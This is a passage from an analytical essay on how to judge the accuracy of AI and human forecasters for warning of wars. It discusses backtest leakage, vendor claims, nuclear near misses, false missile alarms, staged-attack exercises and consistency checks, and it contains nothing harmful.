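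Across all 42 questions, the average difference between the models' probability and the outcome was 0.28. This measure isn't a proper scoring rule, because it can reward overconfidence. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, but a forecast of 100% has an expected error of only 0.30. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models that give extreme probabilities may look better than they are, and they put more weight on the pattern across subjects. The models did best on the economic effects of the war, with an average error of 0.21, and worst on how the war would widen and on political signals, both with 0.33. Those two subjects depend more on leaders' intentions, as does the decision to start a war.

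### Long-range forecasts and catastrophes

Human forecasters have longer records than AI systems, and these can show whether accuracy carries over from one kind of question to another. "Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics", a 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change, though both are rare events in world politics.

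Tetlock and colleagues also recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. If a nuclear war had happened before 2022, the specialists would have lost the advantage they had built up over 25 years.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months estimating the risks of catastrophes and trying to persuade one another, with financial incentives for accuracy and persuasiveness. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median nuclear expert gave 8%. For human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median estimates were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The two groups' estimates barely converged during the tournament.

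The tournament included shorter-term questions, partly to find out whose long-term estimates deserved more trust. In 2025 the institute published the results for the questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters did not hold systematically different views about the long-term danger from AI. Short-term accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer the low estimates of that danger to the high ones.

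If better forecasters could see something about catastrophes that others missed, their estimates should have been consistently higher or lower than the others', but there was no such pattern. This doesn't prove that accuracy never carries over, because nobody can score the estimates for 2100 yet, and nearly all the participants were skilled, which makes it harder to detect a link between skill and anything else.

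One resolved question involved an event without precedent. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in 2025. The likelihood ratio is 3.7 in favour of the experts, though their estimate was also far too low. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 2.3% event happen, but both groups also underestimated AI's progress on other tests, so bad luck is not the whole explanation.

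### How far general skill can count

Accuracy on ordinary questions is evidence of accuracy on war to the extent that both require the same work. A good election forecaster finds comparable past cases, reads a lot of news, weighs conflicting reports and changes its estimate by a sensible amount when something happens, all of which also helps in forecasting a war. A poor record on ordinary questions is therefore a good reason to reject a system for strategic warning.

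A good record on ordinary questions is weaker evidence, and adding to it soon stops helping. Suppose that 80% of the systems that would be good at warning of new wars are excellent on ordinary questions, and so are 30% of those that would be bad at it. Proof that a system is excellent on ordinary questions then has a likelihood ratio of 80/30, or about 2.7, which would raise a government's estimate of the chance that the system is good at warning from 50% to 73%. Another hundred thousand ordinary questions wouldn't raise the estimate further, because they would only confirm that the system is excellent on such questions.

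Direct evidence has no such limit. Suppose a good system catches 80% of new wars and a bad one 40%, with the same false-alarm rate. Each new war that a system catches then doubles the odds that it is the good one (a likelihood ratio of 2). Two catches multiply the odds by 4, which is more than any number of questions about elections and car deliveries could do.

The figures of 80% and 30% are invented, and the argument depends on them. If every system that excelled on ordinary questions was also good at warning, ordinary records would be nearly all a government needed. Researchers could estimate the real figures using the public tournaments, which hundreds of AI systems have entered. An organiser could add a few hundred questions about new conflicts of any size, including border clashes and coups, and check whether the systems that do best on the other questions also do best on these. The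 existing conflict questions would not be a substitute, because they are mostly about whether violence will rise or fall.

Accuracy on ordinary questions may carry over less well to wars that are rarer and more unusual. Forecasters have few comparable cases, so they have to decide which very different events to learn from. A war may also depend on one leader's secret decision, which public sources won't reveal. And an attacker may deliberately mislead forecasters, for example by staging a military exercise to hide preparations, which isn't a concern when forecasting a company's quarterly car deliveries.

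Habits that help on ordinary questions may even do harm on questions about war. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for a tournament, but if it leads a system to forecast a 2% chance of a war whose true probability is 4%, the error will barely affect the system's Brier score, and a government may wrongly decide against a precaution.

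Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and is enthusiastic about AI forecasters, met the same problem when he asked two of them about an unprecedented treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. He reports that they put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. His movement was spending much of its money on trying to bring about such a treaty, and he decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He admitted that this looked bad, since he was rejecting their advice the first time it seriously challenged him. He may have been right about the systems' limits, but he could not tell from their record on ordinary questions.

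## Backtests, near misses and exercises as substitutes for real cases

New wars are rare, and accuracy in forecasting elections or share prices may not carry over to forecasting wars. Developers can get more cases of roughly the right kind by testing their systems on past crises, studying near misses, or simulating attacks in exercises.

### How the answer gets into a backtest

Backtesting a statistical model is fairly simple, since the developer can fit it to data up to 2021 and test it on 2022. But the developer has to use the data that were available at the time, not later revisions. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases now hold only the revised figures. Researchers also revise death counts from wars later.

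Language models are harder to test because they may have read about the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several less obvious ways the answer can leak to the model.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers in a backtest. In 2021, nobody knew whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that she did not, because the question must already have been settled to be included, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a backtest run in 2026 would be unlikely to include the question "Will China invade Taiwan before 2035?" unless China had invaded. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. Backtests can avoid this problem by using only questions that would be settled by the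 time of the test whatever the answer.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because their details can give away the answer. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right. A question about whether Egyptian troops would use water pumps to breach the sand wall along the Suez Canal would be just as revealing.

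Search engines also leak later information into backtests. Many forecasters search for news, so a backtest has to limit them to pages from before the forecast date, but page dates are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues found a page supposedly from January 2024 that highlighted a Nobel Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine selects which ones to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with Covid-19.

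A model's official cutoff date is only a rough guide to when its training data ends. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it did not know when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This might have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a November meeting in advance. Even so, the researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the events used in a backtest.

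That leaves very few wars to test a new model on. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly solves this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with nine models and 477 forecasting questions, some of which had resolved before all the models' knowledge cutoffs and some after. The models did much better on the first group, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap in business but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers those events so heavily.

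To check whether the later questions were just harder, the researchers looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, although the two scored about the same on questions whose answers neither could have known. Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned a later event, yet they had larger gaps than the others.

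A modest leak of outcomes into a model's training data can ruin a backtest. Suppose that without the leak a model would give a 20% chance of war in each of twenty crises, ten of which ended in war. The leak raises its forecasts to 40% for the ten wars and lowers them to 10% for the rest. Each war then multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the leaky forecasts by 2, and each peaceful crisis multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Over the twenty cases the ratio reaches about 3,300 to 1, all of it due to the leak.

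### Models that have never read the outcome

Developers can avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before the cutoff. Several groups have built such models with a version for each year, mostly for finance. In principle, someone could ask a 2013 version about Crimea and a 2021 version about the invasion of Ukraine.

These models are small. The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters, and its language comprehension approaches that of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes its models' results as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. If a weak model with no knowledge of the outcome could pick out the crises that led to war, the text must have contained usable signs, but if it failed, a stronger model might still have succeeded.

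Some of these models go back much further. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from 1700 to 1913, so it could be tested on the crisis of July 1914 without information about how it ended. But nearly 98% of the text comes from a collection of library books, which is a poor substitute for the newspapers and diplomatic reports of that summer. The model also answered only 43% of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model, though science has advanced since 1913.

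Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult even here. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes from later decades. An earlier model with a 1930 cutoff could correctly name who was American president in 1936.

A backtest of a dated model also tests only that model. A government buying a current system would still need some reason to think the two fail in similar ways.

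### Crises that ended in peace

A backtest without leakage can still mislead if it includes the wrong cases. For example, a backtest might cover 1,000 country-years, of which ten contained a crisis that led to war, ten contained a crisis that ended peacefully, and 980 were calm. Suppose the system warns in eight of the first ten, six of the second ten and none of the rest. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 6 out of 990, or 0.6%, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 132. Among the crises alone, however, the false-alarm rate is 60% and the likelihood ratio is 1.3, so the system can recognise a crisis but can barely tell which ones will lead to war.

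Calm years in safe countries are easy to predict. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that if a model predicted stability in Denmark and instability in Niger, most policymakers would say they hadn't needed a model to know that. A fair backtest therefore needs many harder cases, such as the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–02, when hundreds of thousands of troops faced each other for months, or Russia's build-up near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, lists around 500 crises since 1918, and most did not become full-scale wars.

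Whoever picks the cases should choose them by how they began, for example by taking every build-up above a certain size. They should fix the model and the scoring before looking at any results, then publish every forecast. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* at least discloses that it counted 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years. Its best model would rank a randomly chosen unstable year above a randomly chosen quiet one about 95% of the time, though many of those comparisons are presumably between countries as different as Denmark and Niger.

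A backtest with many questions can also test less than it appears to. Paleka and colleagues point out that many outcomes may depend on one big event, so a forecaster that bets everything on that event will sometimes top the ranking by luck. A backtest on 2022 could include hundreds of questions about sanctions, gas prices and refugees, and a system that assumed Russia would invade Ukraine would do well on most of them. The researchers recommend testing over several separate periods.

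### Verisk on Iran and on collapsing governments

Verisk Maplecroft, a British risk consultancy, sells a Predictive War Index that estimates the probability of war in a country over the next 12 months. *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (Naik, 2026) reports the company's claim that in early January 2026, about a month and a half before the war in Iran began, the index would have shown a 66% probability of war there.

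The training data end in 2022, so the model can't have learned about the war directly. But Verisk released the index in late May, three months after the war started, so the company could have adjusted the model, or chosen which result to advertise, with the war in mind. A simple rule might also have done as well. The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023) cites researchers at Conflict Forecast, an academic project, who say about 90% of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one in the same country. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran in June 2025, so anyone who applied that rule in January would have put Iran on the list.

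A list of the other countries that the index rated at 66% or more would help most. If the index is accurate, about two thirds of them should have had a war within the year. Neither Naik's article nor Verisk Maplecroft's launch statement includes such a list or a false-alarm rate.

Verisk Maplecroft's *Political Risk Outlook* (2024), published that November, called a regional war that drew in the United States more directly "unlikely for now" but a risk. American bombers struck Iran seven months later. Because the forecast gave no probability, it is impossible to judge whether it was wrong, or by how much.

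Verisk's other claim looks better because it concerns live forecasts. A model that it launched in October 2023 has correctly predicted six of the seven government collapses since then, according to Naik. The value of this depends on how many governments the model expected to fall. If it covers 196 countries, as one of Verisk's other indices does, and kept the same countries on its list throughout, the possibilities look like this:

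| Countries on the danger list | Share of them that collapsed | Likelihood ratio of being listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 41 |
| 20 | 30% | 12 |
| 40 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 80 | 7.5% | 2.2 |

The company hasn't said which row applies. A list of 40 is plausible, because Verisk Maplecroft's *Anatomy of a coup* (2022) claimed that nearly every country with a successful coup in the previous five years had been in the top 40 of an earlier index.

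It also isn't clear what counts as a correct prediction. One of the six is the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. A Verisk data scientist attributed the high risk there to economic problems and a history of instability, but an American military raid removed Maduro, and the vice-president took over.

*Anatomy of a coup* is more useful as evidence, because it named eight countries in advance as among the most vulnerable: Bolivia, Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon, Guinea, Iraq, Kyrgyzstan, Madagascar and Zimbabwe. The company stressed that it was not saying a coup would happen. None of the eight had a successful coup in 2022, the year the list was for, while Burkina Faso, which was not on it, had one that September. Four more followed by the end of 2025, in Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Over that longer period, the list included two of the five countries that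 had coups, and being on it had a likelihood ratio of about 13. This is a decent result from very few cases, and anyone can check it, unlike the figure of six out of seven.

### Rhombus Power and Raven Sentry

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, is said to have predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. According to Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, the company made the forecast with 80% certainty for an unnamed American government client. The company's head, Anshu Roy, told The National in 2023 that its system detected unusual activity at certain strategic locations, then examined details as fine as business transactions near Russian bases.

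Neither a copy of the forecast from before the invasion nor a list of the company's other forecasts appears to be public. A worthless system could produce a success like this. If it forecast an 80% chance of war in each of ten crises where the real chance was 10%, there would be a 65% chance that at least one ended in war and could be presented as a correct forecast.

Even if the forecast was exactly as described, others were giving the same warning. American officials were already worried about Russian troop movements that autumn, and Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026) describes how much the CIA had discovered about Vladimir Putin's plans. If Rhombus worked from public sources alone, that would be an achievement, but it would not show that the system could warn of an attack the CIA had missed.

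The claim has also come to seem more authoritative by being repeated. Balakrishnan and colleagues, who are otherwise cautious, cite the "reportedly accurate" Ukraine predictions to demonstrate what AI could do for forecasting, and their source is the same news report.

Their other example is Raven Sentry, which the American military began developing in 2019 to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres in Afghanistan. A consultant to Rhombus says in a Gradient Consulting post titled *The Economist* that Rhombus built it, so the two success stories are not independent.

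Raven Sentry is nevertheless the best documented of these systems. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who led the project, described it in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal. According to The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*, the developers trained a neural network on three declassified databases of past attacks. It then monitored news, social media, weather and commercial satellite images. Attacks were more likely when it was warmer than 4°C, dry, and dark enough for attackers to move unseen. The system usually gave a warning only when several unusual signs coincided.

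By October 2020 the system was 70% accurate, about the same as human analysts but much faster. It is unclear what the 70% refers to, and The Decoder's account includes neither the base rate of attacks nor the false-alarm rate. If attacks came in 5% of weeks and 70% of all forecasts were right, the system was worse than one that never warned, which would have been right 95% of the time. If instead 70% of its warnings were followed by attacks, a warning had an excellent likelihood ratio of 44, but that ratio would fall to 2.3 if attacks came in half of all weeks.

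Attacks in Afghanistan were frequent enough to measure the system's accuracy properly. But the system predicted the next attack in a long war from hundreds of earlier ones, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how well AI can warn of rare strategic events.

### How nuclear regulators score near misses

Serious reactor accidents are about as rare as large wars, and regulators have long tried to learn from near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls these events precursors. When something goes wrong at a plant, the commission's analysts take the failure as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

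Suppose a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water, and the backup pumps start as they should. If the pumps fail 1 time in 100, and operators then fail to restore cooling by hand 1 time in 10, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. The commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Adding up the probabilities for all events and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough accident rate, even if no accident has occurred.

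Joseph Minarick and Carol Kukielka published the first large study of this kind in 1982. They found 169 precursors at American plants from 1969 to 1979 and estimated that severe core damage would occur between 1.7 and 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years. The official safety study of 1975 had put the risk of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. The industry's safety institute disputed the new estimate and produced a much lower one. A few events, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, accounted for most of the total, so even an estimate based on precursors still depended partly on rare cases.

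Near misses are perhaps more valuable as descriptions of how things fail. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so nothing serious happened. Eighteen months later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was at nearly full power and nobody had warned the operators about Davis-Besse.

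A government could score a warning system's near misses in the same way. If an AI missed preparations for a border raid, and an analyst caught them only by luck, the government would estimate how likely the other safeguards were to fail too.

### Three false missile alarms

On November 9, 1979, a massive Soviet attack appeared on screens at the American missile-warning centre in Colorado, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate command post and Strategic Air Command. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live system.

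On June 3, 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two incoming missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing without any logic, and the displays differed between command posts. The false alarm recurred three days later. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip that put twos in place of zeros in messages that normally reported no missiles.

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

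The three American false alarms, counting June 6, came within 18 months, or about one every 180 days. If the system was sure to show a real attack, an alarm was about 180 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. On an ordinary day, when the chance of attack might be 1 in 100,000, an alarm would have raised it to only about 0.2%. On a day in a grave crisis, when the chance might be 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would have raised it to 15%. The officers' calm in 1979 is therefore weak evidence of how they would have reacted in a crisis.

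The alarms also tested the safeguards, and a different one worked each time. Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles would not have helped in 1979, because the people who wrote the exercise had made the attack look realistic. Agreement between the command posts would also have been misleading, since they were all showing the same false data. The useful safeguard in 1979 was a check on sensors that the error had not reached.

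But none of the alarms can be used to estimate the hit rate, because an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time.

A precursor score for such an alarm is also much less certain than one for a reactor. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate by testing it thousands of times, but the safeguards against a mistaken nuclear launch include the judgement of a president with a few minutes to decide, which has no known failure rate. If the score is the product of three probabilities and each could be three times too low, the score could be 27 times too low.

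### What counts as a near miss

In October 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American warning system had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks, plus a handful of more serious ones. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think-tank, listed 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. The two counts use different thresholds. Either could be reasonable, but the choice largely determines how dangerous the system looks.

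Nuclear plants must report certain kinds of events by law, and the regulator scores those events by a published rule. Military warning systems have no comparable public process. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 stayed secret until the 1990s. A company that sells an AI warning system has little reason to disclose that the system nearly missed an attack. An outside body with access to the system's logs could set a scoring rule in advance and apply it to the whole record, including uneventful days.

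People also draw opposite lessons from the same near miss, since one person may notice that the safeguards held and another that only one of them did. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, business-school professors at Georgetown University, found in experiments published in 2008 that people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices afterwards than people who did not know about one, apparently because the good outcome reassured them.

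Wars that almost happened are harder to use than false alarms. They could test the hit rate, because a good system should have given war a high probability beforehand. But the test requires evidence that war really was close, and historians still disagree about that for Egypt in May 1973.

### Staged attacks

An exercise avoids this difficulty because its designers know the answer. Airports have used this method for years, since real bombs in luggage are far too rare to measure how well screeners detect them. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a picture of a fictional weapon to the image of a real bag and record whether the screener notices.

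Designers could also test a warning system with planted attacks. They might fabricate reports, satellite images and intercepted messages about a crisis between two invented countries, then give the system two otherwise identical versions, only one of which shows field hospitals and blood supplies moving to the front. The difference between its two forecasts shows how much weight it gives to that sign. Using invented countries also prevents a language model from matching the fictional case to a famous crisis and recalling the outcome, though it may still detect that it is being tested.

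Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a simulation platform that would combine real and synthetic data and simulate the factors behind a conflict thousands of times. If 1,000 runs from the same starting point produced 30 wars, the correct forecast would be close to 3%, and a developer could check whether the warning system said 3% or 1%. That check would take centuries in the real world. A simulation can also run the same crisis with and without a warning, which would show directly whether the warning prevented a war.

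All of this is true only inside the simulation. Nobody knows how likely a real leader is to attack when cornered, so the designers had to choose a likelihood for the fictional one, and a system that gets the right answer has learned their theory of war.

Planted signals have the same limit. If a system caught 29 staged attacks out of 29, the government could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of attacks of the kind its designers thought of. Suppose it actually catches 95% of those and 30% of the kinds they did not think of. If 70% of real attackers would do something the designers had imagined, the overall hit rate is 76%. If only a third would, it is 52%, which is too low to justify dropping the standing precaution in the first section's example. Staging another thousand attacks would give a more precise estimate of the 95% rate, but no evidence about the 30% rate or about how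 many real attackers would do something the designers had not imagined.

Airport security shows how large this difference can be. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had smuggled fake weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Unlike a test that uses stock pictures, this one let the investigators choose how to hide the items.

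Attacks are also more common in exercises than in reality. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Analysts who expect several attacks in an exercise will probably be more alert than they would be after ten quiet years.

Testing the system and its analysts realistically would mean planting test signals in the live system, which is how the alarm of November 1979 started. The Air Force later built a separate facility for such tests. That is safer, but a separate copy may lack some of the real system's faults. If an AI searches the open internet, fake reports planted there to test it could also alarm other governments. An AI that learns from new data might keep treating a staged attack as real unless someone removed the test data.

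The best way to discover unexpected methods of attack is to let someone else play the attacker. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the forces of an unnamed Gulf state. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, so there were no radio messages to intercept, and sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

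A government could test an AI warning system by paying an outside team for each staged attack that the system misses, and by giving the team its own AI to search through thousands of ways to disguise the preparations. If the team succeeds, the government has found a real weakness without waiting for a war. If the team fails, that is stronger evidence that the system works than a pass on the designers' own scenarios, but how much stronger depends on whether the team is as inventive as the enemy and has had as long to prepare.

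## Consistency, agreement and reasons that people can check

People can gather some evidence about a warning system without any attack, real or staged. They can check whether its probabilities contradict one another and whether other forecasters agree with it. If it gives reasons, they can check those too.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

Suppose someone asks a system three separate questions about a hostile neighbour. It gives a 20% chance that the neighbour will mobilise its reserves this year, a 40% chance that it will attack if it mobilises, and a 3% chance that it will both mobilise and attack. These can't all be right, because the first two imply an 8% chance of both (40% of 20%).

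One way to measure the contradiction is to treat the probabilities as prices. A ticket that pays $100 if the neighbour mobilises should cost $20, and the system should be equally willing to buy or sell at that price. A bettor could then make three trades with it:

| The bettor's trade | No mobilisation | Mobilisation, no attack | Mobilisation and attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells 0.4 of a ticket on mobilisation for $8 | +$8 | −$32 | −$32 |
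| Sells a ticket on attack for $40, with a refund if there is no mobilisation | $0 | +$40 | −$60 |
| Buys a ticket on both for $3 | −$3 | −$3 | +$97 |
| Total | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

The system loses $5 whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, showed in the 1930s that a forecaster can be made to lose money for certain in this way if, and only if, its probabilities break the laws of probability. The loss proves that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one. The 3% would be consistent with the other numbers if the chance of mobilisation were 7.5%, or if the chance of an attack after mobilisation were 15%.

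People make similar mistakes. In "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also break off. Their average was 0.47%, although both events together can't be more likely than a break in relations alone. A detailed story makes an event easier to imagine, so any warning method built on scenarios can make an event seem more likely than it is.

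In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using contradictions between an AI system's answers to find mistakes when nobody can grade the answers. For example, GPT-4 forecast that sports records would rise and fall over the years, though a record can only improve. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten kinds of check and tried them on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models answered 5,000 sets of related questions. The paper measures each contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee from it in a particular kind of betting market, where a contradiction of a given size counts for more if the event is unlikely. For example, a model that gives 50% to an event and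 60% to its opposite narrowly fails the check, with a total ten points above 100%. A model that gives 1% to a war and 96% to no war also fails, though its total is only three points below 100%. This weighting suits strategic warning, where the difference between 1% and 4% can change a decision.

Models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were only weakly related to accuracy. The questions with known answers all resolved within a few months in 2024, so the result doesn't show that the link holds for wars.

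Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent with one another. It reduced the kinds of contradiction it targeted, but it did not reduce other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate. Consistency may therefore be mostly a by-product of forecasting well. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a later study that supports this, in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced contradictions that nobody had targeted.

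A language model's forecasts still often contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) finds more contradictions when the questions have many logical links, even in models that do well on simpler sets. A crisis raises many linked questions, for instance about a blockade, an invasion, allied intervention and the use of nuclear weapons. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), language-model forecasters are usually incoherent, because users ask about each event separately and nothing makes the answers agree. It also warns that simply moving two contradictory forecasts towards each other can make one better and the other worse, and recommends comparing the evidence behind them.

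Failing consistency checks is much stronger evidence than passing them. Suppose 95% of good systems and 60% of bad ones would pass. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the system being bad, but a pass has a ratio of only 1.6 in favour of it being good. Passing is even weaker evidence if the developer calculates some of the answers from the others. Two systems can also both be coherent and disagree widely about the danger. If one gives 2% to mobilisation, 10% to an attack after mobilisation and 0.2% to both, and another gives 20%, 40% and 8%, both are coherent, but the second puts the probability of mobilisation and attack 40 times higher.

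### Scoring forecasters against one another

If no outcome will be available, a forecaster's answers can at least be compared with other people's. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose doing this as follows:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two teams that have no contact.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
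3. The closer the prediction is to that median, the more the organisers pay.

A forecaster who is rewarded for matching another team's forecast does best by working hard if they expect that team to work hard and get near the truth. But if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy, they can also succeed by being lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and win each time. Only the careful answer remains stable if all three know that at least one of them always does the work, and believe that careful work leads everyone to the same number.

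To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, less than a month ahead. They randomly assigned each person to be offered a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize by lottery. On the main measure, people paid for matching the panel were as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try. However, anyone can reasonably expect superforecasters to be roughly right about next month's oil price. If the question were about an unprecedented war, participants might only be guessing at the panel's shared opinion.

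Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. The other team is much less likely to have secret intelligence. Suppose a secret report raises an analyst's estimate of war from 5% to 40%, but each of the other team's 50 members has only a 0.1% chance of having seen it. The chance that the other team knows is then about 5%, so a forecast of 6.7% has the highest expected payment, and the analyst would lose money on average by reporting 40%.

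Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using the method for risks where nobody can score the forecasts in time. A participant's best answer would then depend heavily on which panel the organisers used. In the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, for example, the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction was six times the superforecasters'.

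The Bayesian truth serum gives people a reason to report unpopular views. Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, introduced it in "A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data" (2004). Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 30% of analysts say that an attack is coming, but on average they predicted that only 15% would say so. Each analyst who said yes gets ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and each who said no gets ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. Analysts also earn points for accurately predicting the share giving each answer.

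Honest answers score well because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. An analyst who expects an attack has some reason to believe that other analysts do too, and so should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec's proof assumes a large number of people who began with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have since seen. Honesty is the best strategy only if the others are also honest.

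A version that Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017 can identify the correct answer even when only a minority gives it. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. People who know that it is Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia, so the correct answer is more popular than the group predicted. This could help when a few analysts have seen a crucial report and know that most of their colleagues have not. But the method can't produce evidence of an attack if no analyst has seen any.

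### When several models agree

When several AI models give a government the same answer to a question, their agreement is less reassuring if they often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models made more similar errors, so models' errors may become more alike as they improve.

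In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting didn't reliably select the correct answer.

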